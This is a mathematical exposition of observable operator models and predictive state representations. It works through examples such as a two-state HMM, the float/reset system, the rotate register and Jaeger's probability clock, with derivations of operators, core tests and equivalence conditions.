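The operator turns the function for $h$ into the function for $h$ followed by $a$, multiplied by the probability of $a$ after $h$. It is linear because evaluating a weighted sum of functions at $at$ gives the same weighted sum of their values there. Jaeger starts from the second equation, which defines the operator on a basis, and then proves it for all histories. Anyszka (2024), in *Towards an Approximation Theory of Observable Operator Models*, checks that the choice of histories for the basis makes no difference.

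To get $g_{ha}$ itself, we divide by $p(a\mid h)$, and this step is not linear because the divisor depends on the current state. Suppose the two-state HMM emits $a$. If the chain was certainly in state 1, the new belief is $(1/4,3/4)$, and if it was certainly in state 2, the new belief is $(1,0)$. If the old belief was $(1/2,1/2)$, the new one is $(13/28,15/28)$, whereas a linear update would give the average of the first two results, $(5/8,3/8)$. Those two results get weights 5/7 and 2/7 instead of 1/2 each because state 1 emits $a$ with probability 1/2 and state 2 with probability only 1/5.

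Each observation updates the vector $\tau_hw_0$ linearly, and the vector's entries add up to $P(h)$, so dividing by $P(h)$ once at the end gives the same conditional probabilities as dividing at every step. Jaeger's conclusion that new observations change our knowledge of a process linearly is therefore true up to the scaling factor $P(h)$. Programs usually divide at every step anyway, since $P(h)$ soon becomes too small to store accurately.

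Choosing a basis turns the functions into vectors and the operators into matrices. The two-state process has rank 2, and the functions for the empty history $\varepsilon$ and for the history $a$ form a basis. The operator for $a$ acts on them by

$$\tilde\tau_ag_\varepsilon=\tfrac25\,g_a,\qquad \tilde\tau_ag_a=\tfrac5{16}\,g_{aa}=\tfrac3{16}\,g_\varepsilon+\tfrac18\,g_a.$$

The weights on the right are the columns of its matrix. The same calculation for $b$ completes the model:

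$$\tau_a=\begin{pmatrix}0&3/16\\2/5&1/8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tau_b=\begin{pmatrix}3/7&111/112\\6/35&-17/56\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_0=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of the entries still gives probabilities, because each basis function has the value 1 at the empty test. After a $b$ the vector is $(3/7,6/35)$, whose entries sum to 3/5. Dividing by 3/5 gives $(5/7,2/7)$, the weights that relate the row for $b$ to the other two rows in the previous section. The state now describes the future given the current history as a mixture of two reference futures, rather than describing where a hidden chain might be.

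The matrix for $b$ has a negative entry even though a two-state HMM generates the process. A negative entry may reflect only the choice of basis, so it does not show that no HMM can generate the process.

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) uses coordinates of this kind, with a set of histories as the basis and operators that update the weights. An earlier method by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang in effect uses the histories of length one as the basis. The more general choice works for HMMs for which it is unclear how to find the earlier method's operators.

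Jaeger extends the construction to any stationary process, including those with infinite rank and those in continuous time with continuous values. There is then an operator for each set of values and each length of time. The operator for the union of two sets that do not overlap is the sum of their operators, and the operators for successive stretches of time multiply.

For a process of infinite dimension, the matrices are infinite too, so a computer can only use an approximation. Anyszka looked for a theory of such approximations in a thesis that Jaeger supervised. Jaeger had proposed an *inner product* for stationary processes, which defines length and angle in the space of functions. Standard approximation theorems also require the space to be a *Hilbert space*, meaning that any sequence of functions that get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Anyszka proved that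 the space has this property only when its dimension is finite, so these theorems do not apply directly to the infinite-dimensional case, where they are needed.

### When two OOMs describe the same process

The two-state process now has two OOMs with very different matrices. Jaeger's test for whether OOMs are *equivalent*, meaning that they describe the same process, applies to *minimal* OOMs, whose dimension equals the rank. Two minimal $m$-dimensional OOMs are equivalent exactly when there is an invertible matrix $\rho$ such that

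$$w_0'=\rho w_0,\qquad \tau_a'=\rho\,\tau_a\,\rho^{-1}\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \mathbf 1\rho=\mathbf 1.$$

The last equation requires the columns of $\rho$ to add up to one, so that $\rho$ leaves the sum of a vector's entries unchanged. In the example, the matrix that turns the weights on the two reference histories into beliefs has the beliefs at those histories as its columns:

$$\rho=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&3/8\\1/3&5/8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho\begin{pmatrix}5/7\\2/7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}7/12\\5/12\end{pmatrix}.$$

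If such a $\rho$ exists, the OOMs are equivalent, because each $\rho^{-1}$ in the product for a sequence is next to a $\rho$, and the two cancel. For the converse, Jaeger shows that in any OOM a linear map takes each vector $\tau_hw_0$ to the function $P(h)\,g_h$. If the OOM is minimal, this map sends different vectors to different functions. The functions depend only on the process, so two equivalent minimal OOMs map onto the same space of functions. Applying the first OOM's map and then the inverse of the second's gives $\rho$.

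Thon and Jaeger point out that preserving the sum of the entries is only a convention. If a model may use any row vector $\sigma$ instead of the row of ones, every invertible $\rho$ gives an equivalent model in which $\sigma\rho^{-1}$ replaces $\sigma$.

An OOM that is not minimal has to be reduced first. An OOM is minimal if the vectors $\tau_hw_0$ for all histories $h$ span all $m$ dimensions and the rows $\mathbf 1\tau_t$ for all tests $t$ do too. The earlier source with states A, B and C does not meet the second condition, because A and C have the same future. If two models have different dimensions after reduction, they describe different processes. HMMs are OOMs, so the same method determines whether two HMMs are equivalent.

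After a change of basis, an HMM's operators usually no longer have the form of an HMM. Jaeger (1997) works out when another HMM with the same number of states can generate the same process. If the HMM is minimal, $\mu$ is invertible, and some symbol has a different emission probability in each state, then the only alternatives are the same HMM with its states renamed. The two-state example meets these conditions, so no other two-state HMM generates its process, apart from the one with its states swapped.

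This uniqueness assumes that the hidden process is a Markov chain. Jaeger (1998), in *Discrete-time, discrete-valued observable operator models*, describes a different hidden process behind the same observations. It emits hidden symbols $s_1$ and $s_2$ and may remember earlier ones. An $s_1$ appears to the observer as $a$ with probability 3/4 and as $b$ with probability 1/4, while an $s_2$ always appears as $b$. Its operators are

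$$\tau_{s_1}=\begin{pmatrix}1/6&4/15\\1/2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tau_{s_2}=\begin{pmatrix}1/12&11/15\\1/4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $\tfrac34\tau_{s_1}$ is the old matrix for $a$, and $\tfrac14\tau_{s_1}+\tau_{s_2}$ is the old matrix for $b$. In this model every $a$ comes from $s_1$, whereas in the HMM an $a$ at the first step comes from state 2 with probability 1/6. Speech recognisers often look for the hidden sequence that most probably produced the observations. Jaeger warns that this sequence is not well defined once hidden processes with memory are allowed.

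### Coordinates that are probabilities of future events

Since we can use any basis, we can choose one whose coordinates have a meaning. For a process of dimension $m$, we divide all sequences of some length $k$ into $m$ non-overlapping sets $A_1,\dots,A_m$. Jaeger calls these sets *characteristic events* if there are $m$ histories $h_1,\dots,h_m$ for which the matrix of probabilities $P(A_i\mid h_j)$ is invertible.

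Let row $i$ of $\rho$ be the sum of the rows $\mathbf 1\tau_t$ over all sequences $t$ in $A_i$. Entry $i$ of the new state $\rho w$ is then the probability that the next $k$ symbols form a sequence in $A_i$. These probabilities add up to one because exactly one of the events must occur, so $\rho$ also satisfies the last condition for equivalence. The resulting model is an *interpretable OOM*.

For the two-state process, the events "the next symbol is $a$" and "the next symbol is $b$" are enough. The rows of $\rho$ are the column sums $(1/2,1/5)$ and $(1/2,4/5)$ of the HMM's matrices, and the new operators are

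$$\tau_a=\begin{pmatrix}1/5&3/40\\4/5&-3/40\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tau_b=\begin{pmatrix}-3/10&23/40\\3/10&17/40\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_0=\begin{pmatrix}2/5\\3/5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $\tau_b$ to $w_0$ gives $(9/40,3/8)$, which are the probabilities of $ba$ and $bb$. Dividing by their sum, 3/5, gives $(3/8,5/8)$, the probabilities of $a$ and $b$ after a first $b$. The three OOMs of the process produce these states:

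| what the coordinates are | start | after $b$ | after $ba$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| beliefs about the two hidden states | (2/3, 1/3) | (7/12, 5/12) | (5/12, 7/12) |
| weights on the empty history and on $a$ | (1, 0) | (5/7, 2/7) | (1/7, 6/7) |
| probabilities that the next symbol is $a$ or $b$ | (2/5, 3/5) | (3/8, 5/8) | (13/40, 27/40) |

Not every way of dividing up the sequences works. If we divide the two-symbol sequences of the two-state process into those with equal symbols and those with different symbols, both events have probability one half in every state, as the rows above showed. The coordinates would then always be $(1/2,1/2)$ and would carry no information about the state. Jaeger's short introduction allows any division, and its example is "no $b$ in the next two steps" against "at least one $b$". The 2000 paper rules out the uninformative division by requiring an invertible table.

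That paper also proves that characteristic events exist for every process of finite dimension, if $k$ is large enough. The proof starts from $m$ tests and $m$ histories whose table of predictions is invertible. The rank guarantees that these exist. The proof then extends the tests to a common length by allowing every continuation, removes overlaps, and adds the leftover sequences to a set chosen to keep the table invertible.

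In an interpretable OOM, entry $i$ of $\tau_hw_0$ is the probability of $h$ followed by an event in $A_i$. Jaeger's learning algorithm starts by estimating such probabilities from counts. Interpretable OOMs are also easy to compare by eye. With three characteristic events, every state is a point in a triangle, and plotting the states from a long run gives a picture of the process that Jaeger likens to a fingerprint. The points often seem to form a fractal.

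Thon and Jaeger later relaxed the definition of interpretability. If the row of ones is allowed to change, the sets $A_i$ can overlap, need not cover every sequence, and can each contain a single test. In the two-state process, the predictions of $a$ and $aa$ can then serve as the state. This state starts at $(0.4,0.125)$, and its entries no longer add up to one. The predictions of the core tests in a linear PSR are coordinates of this kind, for systems that also respond to actions.

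## Predictive state representations: a state made of predictions about tests

A *predictive state representation* (PSR) is a model whose state is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests. Littman and colleagues developed it by combining two lines of work. Jaeger had used probabilities of future events as the state of a random process, but mainly for systems without actions. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire had used tests that include actions, but only for machines without randomness. A PSR covers systems with both actions and randomness.

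### Tests for deterministic machines

In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), Rivest and Schapire consider a robot that explores an unknown machine with finitely many states. Each action leads from a given state to one fixed next state. A test is a sequence of actions followed by a check for one sensation, and it either succeeds or fails.

One of their machines is a register of $n$ bits, of which the robot sees only the leftmost. The robot can flip the visible bit or rotate the register left or right, with the bit that drops off one end moving to the other. The test "rotate left, then look for a 1" succeeds exactly when the second bit is 1, and adding a flip before looking makes it succeed exactly when that bit is 0. Any test, however long, depends on just one of the $n$ bits and succeeds either when that bit is 1 or when it is 0. All tests therefore fall into $2n$ groups,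 and tests in the same group always have the same outcome as each other. Rivest and Schapire call the number of groups the *diversity* of the machine. A ten-bit register has 1,024 states but a diversity of 20.

The outcomes of these groups can serve as the state because they are easy to update. After action $b$, a test $t$ has the outcome that "$b$, then $t$" had before. For example, if a three-bit register holds 101, the test "rotate right, then look for a 1" succeeds. Once the robot has rotated right, the test "look for a 1" therefore succeeds. Each action copies outcomes from some groups to others. With this representation, Rivest and Schapire's program took about two minutes to work out the structure of a machine based on Rubik's Cube, which has about $10^{19}$ states.

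In a random system, a test has a probability of success instead of a fixed outcome, and the observations along the way also carry information about the hidden state. Littman and colleagues therefore use tests that specify an observation after every action.

### Core tests, weight vectors and the update

Let $Q=\{q_1,\dots,q_k\}$ be a set of tests, and let $p(Q\mid h)$ be the list of their predictions after history $h$. These are core tests if, for every test $t$, there is a function $f_t$ with

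$$p(t\mid h)=f_t\big(p(Q\mid h)\big)\quad\text{for all histories } h.$$

The function must be the same for all histories. Otherwise the choice of function could carry information about the history, and the list of predictions would not be a sufficient statistic. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) uses the same general definition, which allows any function $f_t$.

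In a *linear PSR*, each $f_t$ is a weighted sum. Every test $t$ then has a *weight vector* $m_t$ with $k$ entries such that

$$p(t\mid h)=p(Q\mid h)\cdot m_t,$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The system-dynamics matrix shows where the weights come from. If its rank is $k$, we can pick $k$ linearly independent columns and let their tests be the core tests. Every other column is a weighted sum of these, and $m_t$ contains the weights for column $t$. Conversely, a linear PSR with $k$ core tests can only generate a matrix of rank $k$ or less.

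There are usually many ways to pick the columns, and some authors allow more columns than necessary. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) uses "core test set" for any set of tests whose columns have the same rank as the whole matrix, and "minimum core test set" for a core test set whose size equals the rank. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) also allows redundant tests, so the rank may be much smaller than the number of core tests. With redundant tests, the predictions are still correct but the weights are no longer unique.

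To update the state after action $a$ and observation $o$, we need the new prediction of each core test. By the definition of a conditional probability,

$$p(q_i\mid hao)=\frac{p(aoq_i\mid h)}{p(ao\mid h)}=\frac{p(Q\mid h)\cdot m_{aoq_i}}{p(Q\mid h)\cdot m_{ao}}.$$

The numerator is the prediction of a longer test, $ao$ followed by $q_i$, and the old state determines it as it does the prediction of any test. The model therefore needs only the starting predictions, a weight vector for each one-step test $ao$, and a weight vector for each extended test $aoq_i$. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, that makes $|A||O|(k^2+k)$ weights.

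The weights for longer tests follow from these. Let $M_{ao}$ be the matrix whose $j$-th column is $m_{aoq_j}$. Then $m_{aot}=M_{ao}m_t$, because the probability of $ao$ followed by $t$ is $p(ao\mid h)$ times the prediction of $t$ from the updated state. The update divides by $p(ao\mid h)$, so that factor cancels. Multiplying one matrix per step gives the weight vector of any test, much as multiplying the operators of an OOM gives the probability of any sequence.

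### Finding core tests in a POMDP

Littman and colleagues proved that any POMDP with $n$ hidden states has a linear PSR with at most $n$ core tests. This matches the rank bound for POMDPs, and their proof also gives an algorithm for finding the tests.

The algorithm describes each test $t$ by its *outcome vector* $u(t)$, which lists the probability of success from each hidden state. The empty test always succeeds, so its vector contains only ones. Putting one more step in front of a test gives

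$$u(aot)(s)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s',o\mid s,a)\,u(t)(s'),$$

where $\Pr(s',o\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the system from $s$ to $s'$ and produces $o$.

The search starts with the empty test and an empty set $Q$. It extends the test by putting each possible step $ao$ in front of it, and adds an extended test to $Q$ if its outcome vector is not a weighted sum of the vectors of tests already in $Q$. It then extends each added test in the same way, and stops when no extension gives a new independent vector. At most $n$ vectors with $n$ entries can be linearly independent, so $Q$ never has more than $n$ tests. Each test in $Q$ is one step longer than either the empty test or another test in $Q$, so none has more than $n$ steps.

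When the search stops, the outcome vector of every one-step extension of a test in $Q$ is a weighted sum of the vectors $u(q_i)$ for the tests $q_i$ in $Q$. By induction, the same is true of tests of any length. Suppose $u(t)$ is a weighted sum of the vectors $u(q_i)$. Since the formula for $u(aot)$ is linear in $u(t)$, $u(aot)$ is the same weighted sum of the vectors $u(aoq_i)$, which are themselves weighted sums of the vectors $u(q_i)$. The prediction $p(t\mid h)$ is the average of $u(t)$ weighted by the beliefs after $h$, so the weights that give $u(t)$ from the vectors $u(q_i)$ also give $p(t\mid h)$ from the predictions $p(q_i\mid h)$.

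In the float/reset system, write $f$ for "float" and $r$ for "reset", so that $f0r0$ means "float and see 0, then reset and see 0". Going through the tests in order of length, the search keeps five:

| test | from position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $r0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $f0r0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $f0f0r0$ | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
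| $f0f0f0r0$ | 1 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |

Position 5 is the rightmost. Below the $r0$ row, each entry is the average of the entries in the two neighbouring positions of the row above. At either end, the position's own entry in the row above replaces the missing neighbour's. For example, the last entry of the $f0f0r0$ row is the average of the entries in positions 4 and 5 of the row above, which are both 1/2.

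The next candidate, $f0f0f0f0r0$, has the outcome vector (15/16, 15/16, 3/4, 3/4, 5/8). The search rejects it because this vector equals $\tfrac14$ of the $f0$ row minus $\tfrac1{16}$ of the $r0$ row plus $\tfrac34$ of the $f0f0r0$ row. Littman and colleagues print the same weights but attach the first two to $r0$ and $f0r0$, which would give 11/32 instead of 5/8 for position 5. The search also rejects extensions that start with a reset. A reset always leads to position 5, so whatever follows the reset has the same probability from every starting position, and the outcome vector is a multiple of the one for $r0$ or $r1$.

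The search covers all hidden states, including any that the system never reaches, so it can return more tests than the linear dimension. If we add an unreachable sixth state in which a float shows 1, the search finds six tests, although the linear dimension is still five.

### The float/reset system in full

Singh and colleagues use a different set of five core tests for the same system. Let $x_k$ be the prediction of the test "float $k$ times, seeing 0 each time, then reset and see 1". The state is $(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$. The system starts in the rightmost position, so the starting state is $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.375,\,0.375)$.

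After a float, the test with $k$ floats has the prediction that the test with $k+1$ floats had before. The first four new entries are therefore the old $x_1$ to $x_4$. The last new entry is the old $x_5$, which is not part of the state. The float/reset table is symmetric, so the relation found earlier between its rows also holds between its columns and gives the missing entry:

$$x_5=x_4+0.75\,x_3-0.75\,x_2-0.0625\,x_1+0.0625\,x_0.$$

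These weights come from the table of transition probabilities for the float action. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the fifth power of any 5×5 matrix is a weighted sum of its lower powers. For the float matrix $F$, the weights are the ones above, and the entries of $F^k$ are the transition probabilities over $k$ floats. Applying the formula step by step gives:

| floats since the last reset | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ from the formula |
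|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.2734 |

In the second row, the formula gives $0.3125+0.28125-0.28125-0.03125+0.03125=0.3125$. Following the probability of each position through five, six and seven floats gives the same three values. Singh and colleagues print the weight $-0.75$ next to $x_3$ instead of $x_2$. With that misprint, the terms weighted $0.75$ and $-0.75$ would cancel, and the first row would end in 0.40625.

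The update formula also divides by the prediction of the step that has just happened. For a float this is 1, since a float always shows 0. Even this constant must be a weighted sum of the state, and it is:

$$x_0-12\,x_2+16\,x_4=1.$$

At the start this equals $1-6+6=1$, and after one float it equals $0.5-4.5+5=1$. The weight vector $m_{f0}$ is therefore $(1,0,-12,0,16)$. A reset shows 1 with probability $x_0$, so it shows 0 with probability $16x_4-12x_2$. After two floats this is $5-4.5=0.5$, the correct value.

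A reset always puts the system back in the rightmost position. The test "reset and see 1, then $q_i$" has the prediction $x_0c_i$, where $c=(1,0.5,0.5,0.375,0.375)$ is the starting state. Dividing by $x_0$ leaves $c_i$. If the reset shows 0, the factor $16x_4-12x_2$ cancels instead. The state therefore returns to its starting value after either observation, which completes the model of the system.

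### Fewer predictions with a non-linear update

Five is the smallest possible number for a linear PSR, because the linear dimension is 5. If the functions $f_t$ may be non-linear, the two predictions $x_0$ and $x_1$ are enough. Both Littman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues point out that these two determine the number of floats since the last reset. After $2m-1$ floats, and again after $2m$ floats, a reset shows 1 with probability

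$$\frac15+\frac25\left[\left(\frac{3+\sqrt5}{8}\right)^m+\left(\frac{3-\sqrt5}{8}\right)^m\right].$$

The numbers in brackets are about 0.65 and 0.10, so the probability falls with $m$ and approaches 0.2. Each value after the initial 1 appears exactly twice in a row, so the pair $(x_0,x_1)$ runs through $(1,0.5)$, $(0.5,0.5)$, $(0.5,0.375)$, $(0.375,0.375)$ and so on, without repeating.

After a float, if the two predictions differ, the new pair is two copies of the smaller one. If they are equal, the new pair is that value followed by the next value in the sequence. No weighted sum can compute this update, because the rule depends on whether the two predictions are equal.

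The savings are larger when a system consists of several independent parts. If an agent acts on one of ten separate copies of the float/reset system at each step, the probability that a test involving several copies succeeds is the product of the probabilities for the separate copies. Products of core predictions from different copies are linearly independent, so a linear PSR needs one core test for every combination of one core test from each copy, or $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ tests. If the formulas may multiply predictions, the $10\times5=50$ core predictions of the separate copies are enough. The number of core tests therefore grows in proportion to the number of parts only if the formulas may multiply, although Littman and colleagues expected the same growth for the linear PSR.

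Wolfe, James and Singh (2008), in *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, use this multiplication to approximate systems too complex for an exact linear PSR. When each observation has several components, such as readings from several sensors, they build a small linear PSR for each component and multiply the predictions. The product is exact if the future components are independent of each other given the history. Otherwise, each small model can also include some of the other components, which makes it larger but no less accurate.

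They also prove that the errors need not build up over time. If compressing the state adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the expected error of the predictions never exceeds a fixed multiple of $\epsilon/\gamma$. Both errors are measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap, over all actions and pairs of starting states, between the distributions of the next hidden state. Random transitions make old errors fade, and a larger $\gamma$ makes them fade faster. For the float action, however, $\gamma$ is zero, since a float from position 1 leads to position 1 or 2 and a float from position 5 leads to position 4 or 5. The bound is then infinite, even though the effect of the starting position fades after a few more floats.

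The number of predictions in a state is a poor measure of its size if any function of them is allowed. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) proves that any exact state of a controlled process must distinguish histories whose predictions differ for some test. This requirement does not limit the number of coordinates, because there are only countably many histories and a single real number could encode any of them in its digits.

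Jaeger warned in 2003 that this could happen with the prediction of a single test. His example is the *probability clock*, a process of linear dimension 3 that emits the symbols $a$ and $b$. The probability of an $a$ is different for every number of $a$'s since the last $b$, so its exact value determines the whole state. However, recovering the state from that value requires a highly non-linear calculation with infinite precision. Jaeger thought such cases were plausibly common, and suggested restricting the functions that a PSR may use.

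### The rotate register and tests with one observation

Rudary and Singh, in *A Nonlinear Predictive State Representation*, found a non-linear PSR that avoids this problem for deterministic systems. They used the same kind of test as Rivest and Schapire. An *e-test* (short for "end test") is a sequence of actions with a single observation at the end, and it ignores any earlier observations.

Their main example is the register with a visible leftmost bit, which they call the rotate register. With $k$ bits it has $2^k$ hidden states, and a linear PSR with ordinary tests also needs $2^k$ core tests, because an ordinary test can check several bits in one run. For example, "rotate left and see 1, rotate left and see 1" succeeds exactly when the second and third bits are both 1, so its prediction is the product of these two bits. There are $2^k$ such products, one for each set of bits, and they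 are linearly independent.

An e-test reveals only one bit $b$ or its opposite, $1-b$, so every e-test prediction is a weighted sum of the $k$ bits and the constant 1. Therefore $k+1$ core e-tests are enough. For ten bits, that is 11 instead of 1,024.

Rudary and Singh give five core e-tests and their update rules for a four-bit register with bits $b_1b_2b_3b_4$. In the table, $F$ flips the visible bit, $R$ rotates the register right, and $L$ rotates it left. $[RR]$ is the prediction that the visible bit will be 1 after two rotations to the right.

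| core e-test | value | after $R$ | after $L$ | after $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[F]$ | $1-b_1$ | $[F]+[FF]-[R]$ | $[F]+[FF]-[L]$ | $[FF]$ |
| $[R]$ | $b_4$ | $[RR]$ | $[FF]$ | $[R]$ |
| $[L]$ | $b_2$ | $[FF]$ | $[RR]$ | $[L]$ |
| $[FF]$ | $b_1$ | $[R]$ | $[L]$ | $[F]$ |
| $[RR]$ | $b_3$ | $[L]$ | $[R]$ | $[RR]$ |

If the register holds 1011, the state in this order is $(0,1,0,1,1)$. After a rotation to the right, the rules give $(0,1,1,1,0)$, the correct state for the new content, 1101. The expression $[F]+[FF]$ is always 1, so the first rule computes one minus the new visible bit.

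The update is linear and needs no division, because the observation that occurs after an action had probability 1. Only the predictions of ordinary tests are non-linear. In a deterministic system, the actions alone fix every observation, so

$$p(a_1o_1a_2o_2\mid h)=p(a_1o_1\mid h)\;p(a_1a_2o_2\mid h),$$

where the last factor is the prediction of an e-test. Longer tests are longer products of the same kind. This formula fails for random systems. If a machine tosses a fair coin once and shows the result twice, each e-test for heads has probability $\tfrac12$, but the probability of seeing heads twice is $\tfrac12$ and not $\tfrac14$. Rudary and Singh proved that core e-tests still give a linear PSR for a random system if there are as many of them as hidden states. They left open whether a smaller set of core e-tests can determine all the predictions of a random system.

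Their method also improves on diversity, which can be far larger than the number of states. In their second example, the *hit register*, the agent sees only whether a "hit" bit is set. It can flip any of $k$ other bits, set the hit bit when those are all 0, or clear the hit bit. There are $2^k+1$ states. A test can combine flips with attempts to set the hit bit to check whether the register started in any chosen set of states, so the diversity is of the order of $2^{2^k}$. Rudary and Singh need only $2^k+1$ core e-tests, because they count linearly independent tests instead of different ones. For $k=3$ that is 9, compared with a diversity of the order of 256. Their representation is never larger than the diversity or the number of states.

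### Input-output OOMs

Jaeger had already extended OOMs to systems with actions in 1998, as *input-output OOMs*. Littman and colleagues did not know of this work when they developed PSRs. An input-output OOM has one starting vector $w_0$ and an operator $\tau^a_o$ for each pair of an action and an observation. For each single action, the operators must form an ordinary OOM. The prediction of a test is

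$$p(a_1o_1\cdots a_ko_k)=\mathbf 1\,\tau^{a_k}_{o_k}\cdots\tau^{a_1}_{o_1}w_0.$$

Thon and Jaeger show how to turn any linear PSR into a model of this form. The starting vector contains the initial predictions for the core tests, and the rows of the operator for $ao$ are the weight vectors $m_{aoq_1},\dots,m_{aoq_k}$. The row that gives the probability is the sum of the vectors $m_{ao}$ over all observations $o$, for any one action $a$. In the float/reset example, it is $(1,0,-12,0,16)$ instead of a row of ones. Linear PSRs and input-output OOMs can therefore describe the same systems.

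The *interpretable* input-output OOMs of 1998 are more limited. As in an interpretable OOM, their state consists of probabilities of characteristic events, but these events must all belong to one fixed sequence of actions so that the entries still add up to one.

Singh and colleagues found a POMDP with four hidden states that no such model can describe. The system starts in $s_0$. From there, either of its two actions, $a$ and $b$, leads to $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, and the observation $o_1$, $o_2$ or $o_3$ identifies the state reached. From each of these three states, either action leads back to $s_0$ and produces the observation $x$ or $y$. Action $a$ gives $x$ from $s_1$ and $y$ from the other two. Action $b$ gives $x$ from $s_2$ and $y$ from the other two.

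An observer of this system always knows the hidden state, but the predictions for one sequence of actions cannot fully represent it. If the sequence starts with $a$, all its tests have the same probabilities from $s_2$ as from $s_3$. The state vector is therefore the same for both states, and the model cannot predict the observation after $b$. If the sequence starts with $b$, the same problem arises with $s_1$ and $s_3$. A longer sequence does not help, because the system returns to $s_0$ after one step and its later behaviour does not depend on which state it left.

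A linear PSR can use tests with different actions, and four are enough:

| hidden state | $ax$ | $bx$ | $ay$ | $ao_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $s_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $s_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are linearly independent, so the predictions of these tests determine all others.

Singh and colleagues concluded that input-output OOMs were of limited use because Jaeger's learning algorithm worked only for the interpretable version. Jaeger accepted the example in 2004. Thon and Jaeger later said that the word "interpretable" had caused the confusion over how the two models are related, because it was defined differently for OOMs, input-output OOMs and PSRs. Under their relaxed definition, every linear PSR is an interpretable input-output OOM, whatever the actions in its core tests. They add that only the very early learning algorithms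 needed an interpretable state.

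## Processes of finite rank that no finite hidden Markov model produces

Jaeger's probability clock is a process of finite rank that no finite HMM produces. Its chance of emitting another $a$ rises and falls with the number of $a$'s since the last $b$. Heller described a slightly different version in 1965, and Singh and colleagues cite Jaeger's version to show that PSRs can represent more systems than POMDPs can.

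### The probability clock

The clock's state is a vector $(x,y,z)$ that starts at $w_0=(0.75,0,0.25)$. The operator for $a$ is

$$\tau_a=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&\cos1&\sin1\\0&-\sin1&\cos1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It halves the vector and turns it by 1 radian, about 57 degrees, around the first axis. The operator for $b$ turns every vector into a multiple of $w_0$. The columns of $\tau_a+\tau_b$ must add up to one, so the multiple is whatever $\tau_a$ leaves over:

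$$\tau_bw=(\mathbf 1w-\mathbf 1\tau_aw)\,w_0.$$

After dividing by the sum of the entries, the state after any $b$ is $w_0$ again. A $b$ therefore wipes out the past, and we only need to follow runs of $a$'s. After $t$ of them, the vector is

$$\tau_a^tw_0=0.5^t\,(0.75,\;0.25\sin t,\;0.25\cos t),$$

and the sum of its entries is the probability of the run:

$$P(a^t)=0.5^t\,\big[0.75+0.25(\sin t+\cos t)\big].$$

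Write $N(t)$ for the expression in square brackets. The probability of another $a$ after $t$ of them is $P(a^{t+1})/P(a^t)=\tfrac12N(t+1)/N(t)$. Without the sine and cosine it would always be one half. With them, it goes up and down:

| $a$'s since the last $b$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability of another $a$ | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.308 | 0.369 | 0.731 | 0.792 | 0.599 | 0.436 |

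A full turn takes $2\pi\approx6.28$ steps, so the pattern roughly repeats every six steps. It never repeats exactly, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns.

The clock has rank 3, because its three-dimensional OOM limits the rank to 3 and the table of the probabilities $P(a^{i+j})$ for $i,j=0,1,2$ has a non-zero determinant. Each $P(a^t)$ is a fixed weighted sum of the three before it:

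$$P(a^{t+3})=1.0403\,P(a^{t+2})-0.5202\,P(a^{t+1})+0.125\,P(a^t).$$

For $t=0$ this gives $0.2271-0.2849+0.125=0.0672$, which is the probability of three $a$'s.

Jaeger explains why such timing is hard for an HMM to model. The HMM can produce a run of $a$'s by staying in one state, but then the run has the same chance of continuing at every step. Or it can pass through a chain of different states, but then longer patterns need more states.

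### The cone criterion

Some processes of finite rank have no finite hidden Markov model because of the geometry of their state vectors. A *convex cone* is a set of vectors that contains every sum of its members and every non-negative multiple of them. A convex cone is *polyhedral* if it has finitely many edges, like an infinitely tall pyramid standing on its tip. Every vector in a polyhedral cone is a non-negative weighted sum of vectors along the edges. Other cones, such as an ice-cream cone, are curved and have infinitely many edges.

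Jaeger restates Heller's cone condition for OOMs. A model that meets the first two conditions in the definition of an OOM also meets the third, which rules out negative probabilities, exactly when there is a convex cone $K$ such that

1. the entries of every vector in $K$ add up to zero or more,
2. $w_0$ is in $K$,
3. every operator maps $K$ into itself.

If such a cone exists, the state vector starts in it and never leaves, so no probability is negative. Conversely, for any valid OOM, the non-negative weighted sums of all the vectors $\tau_hw_0$ form such a cone.

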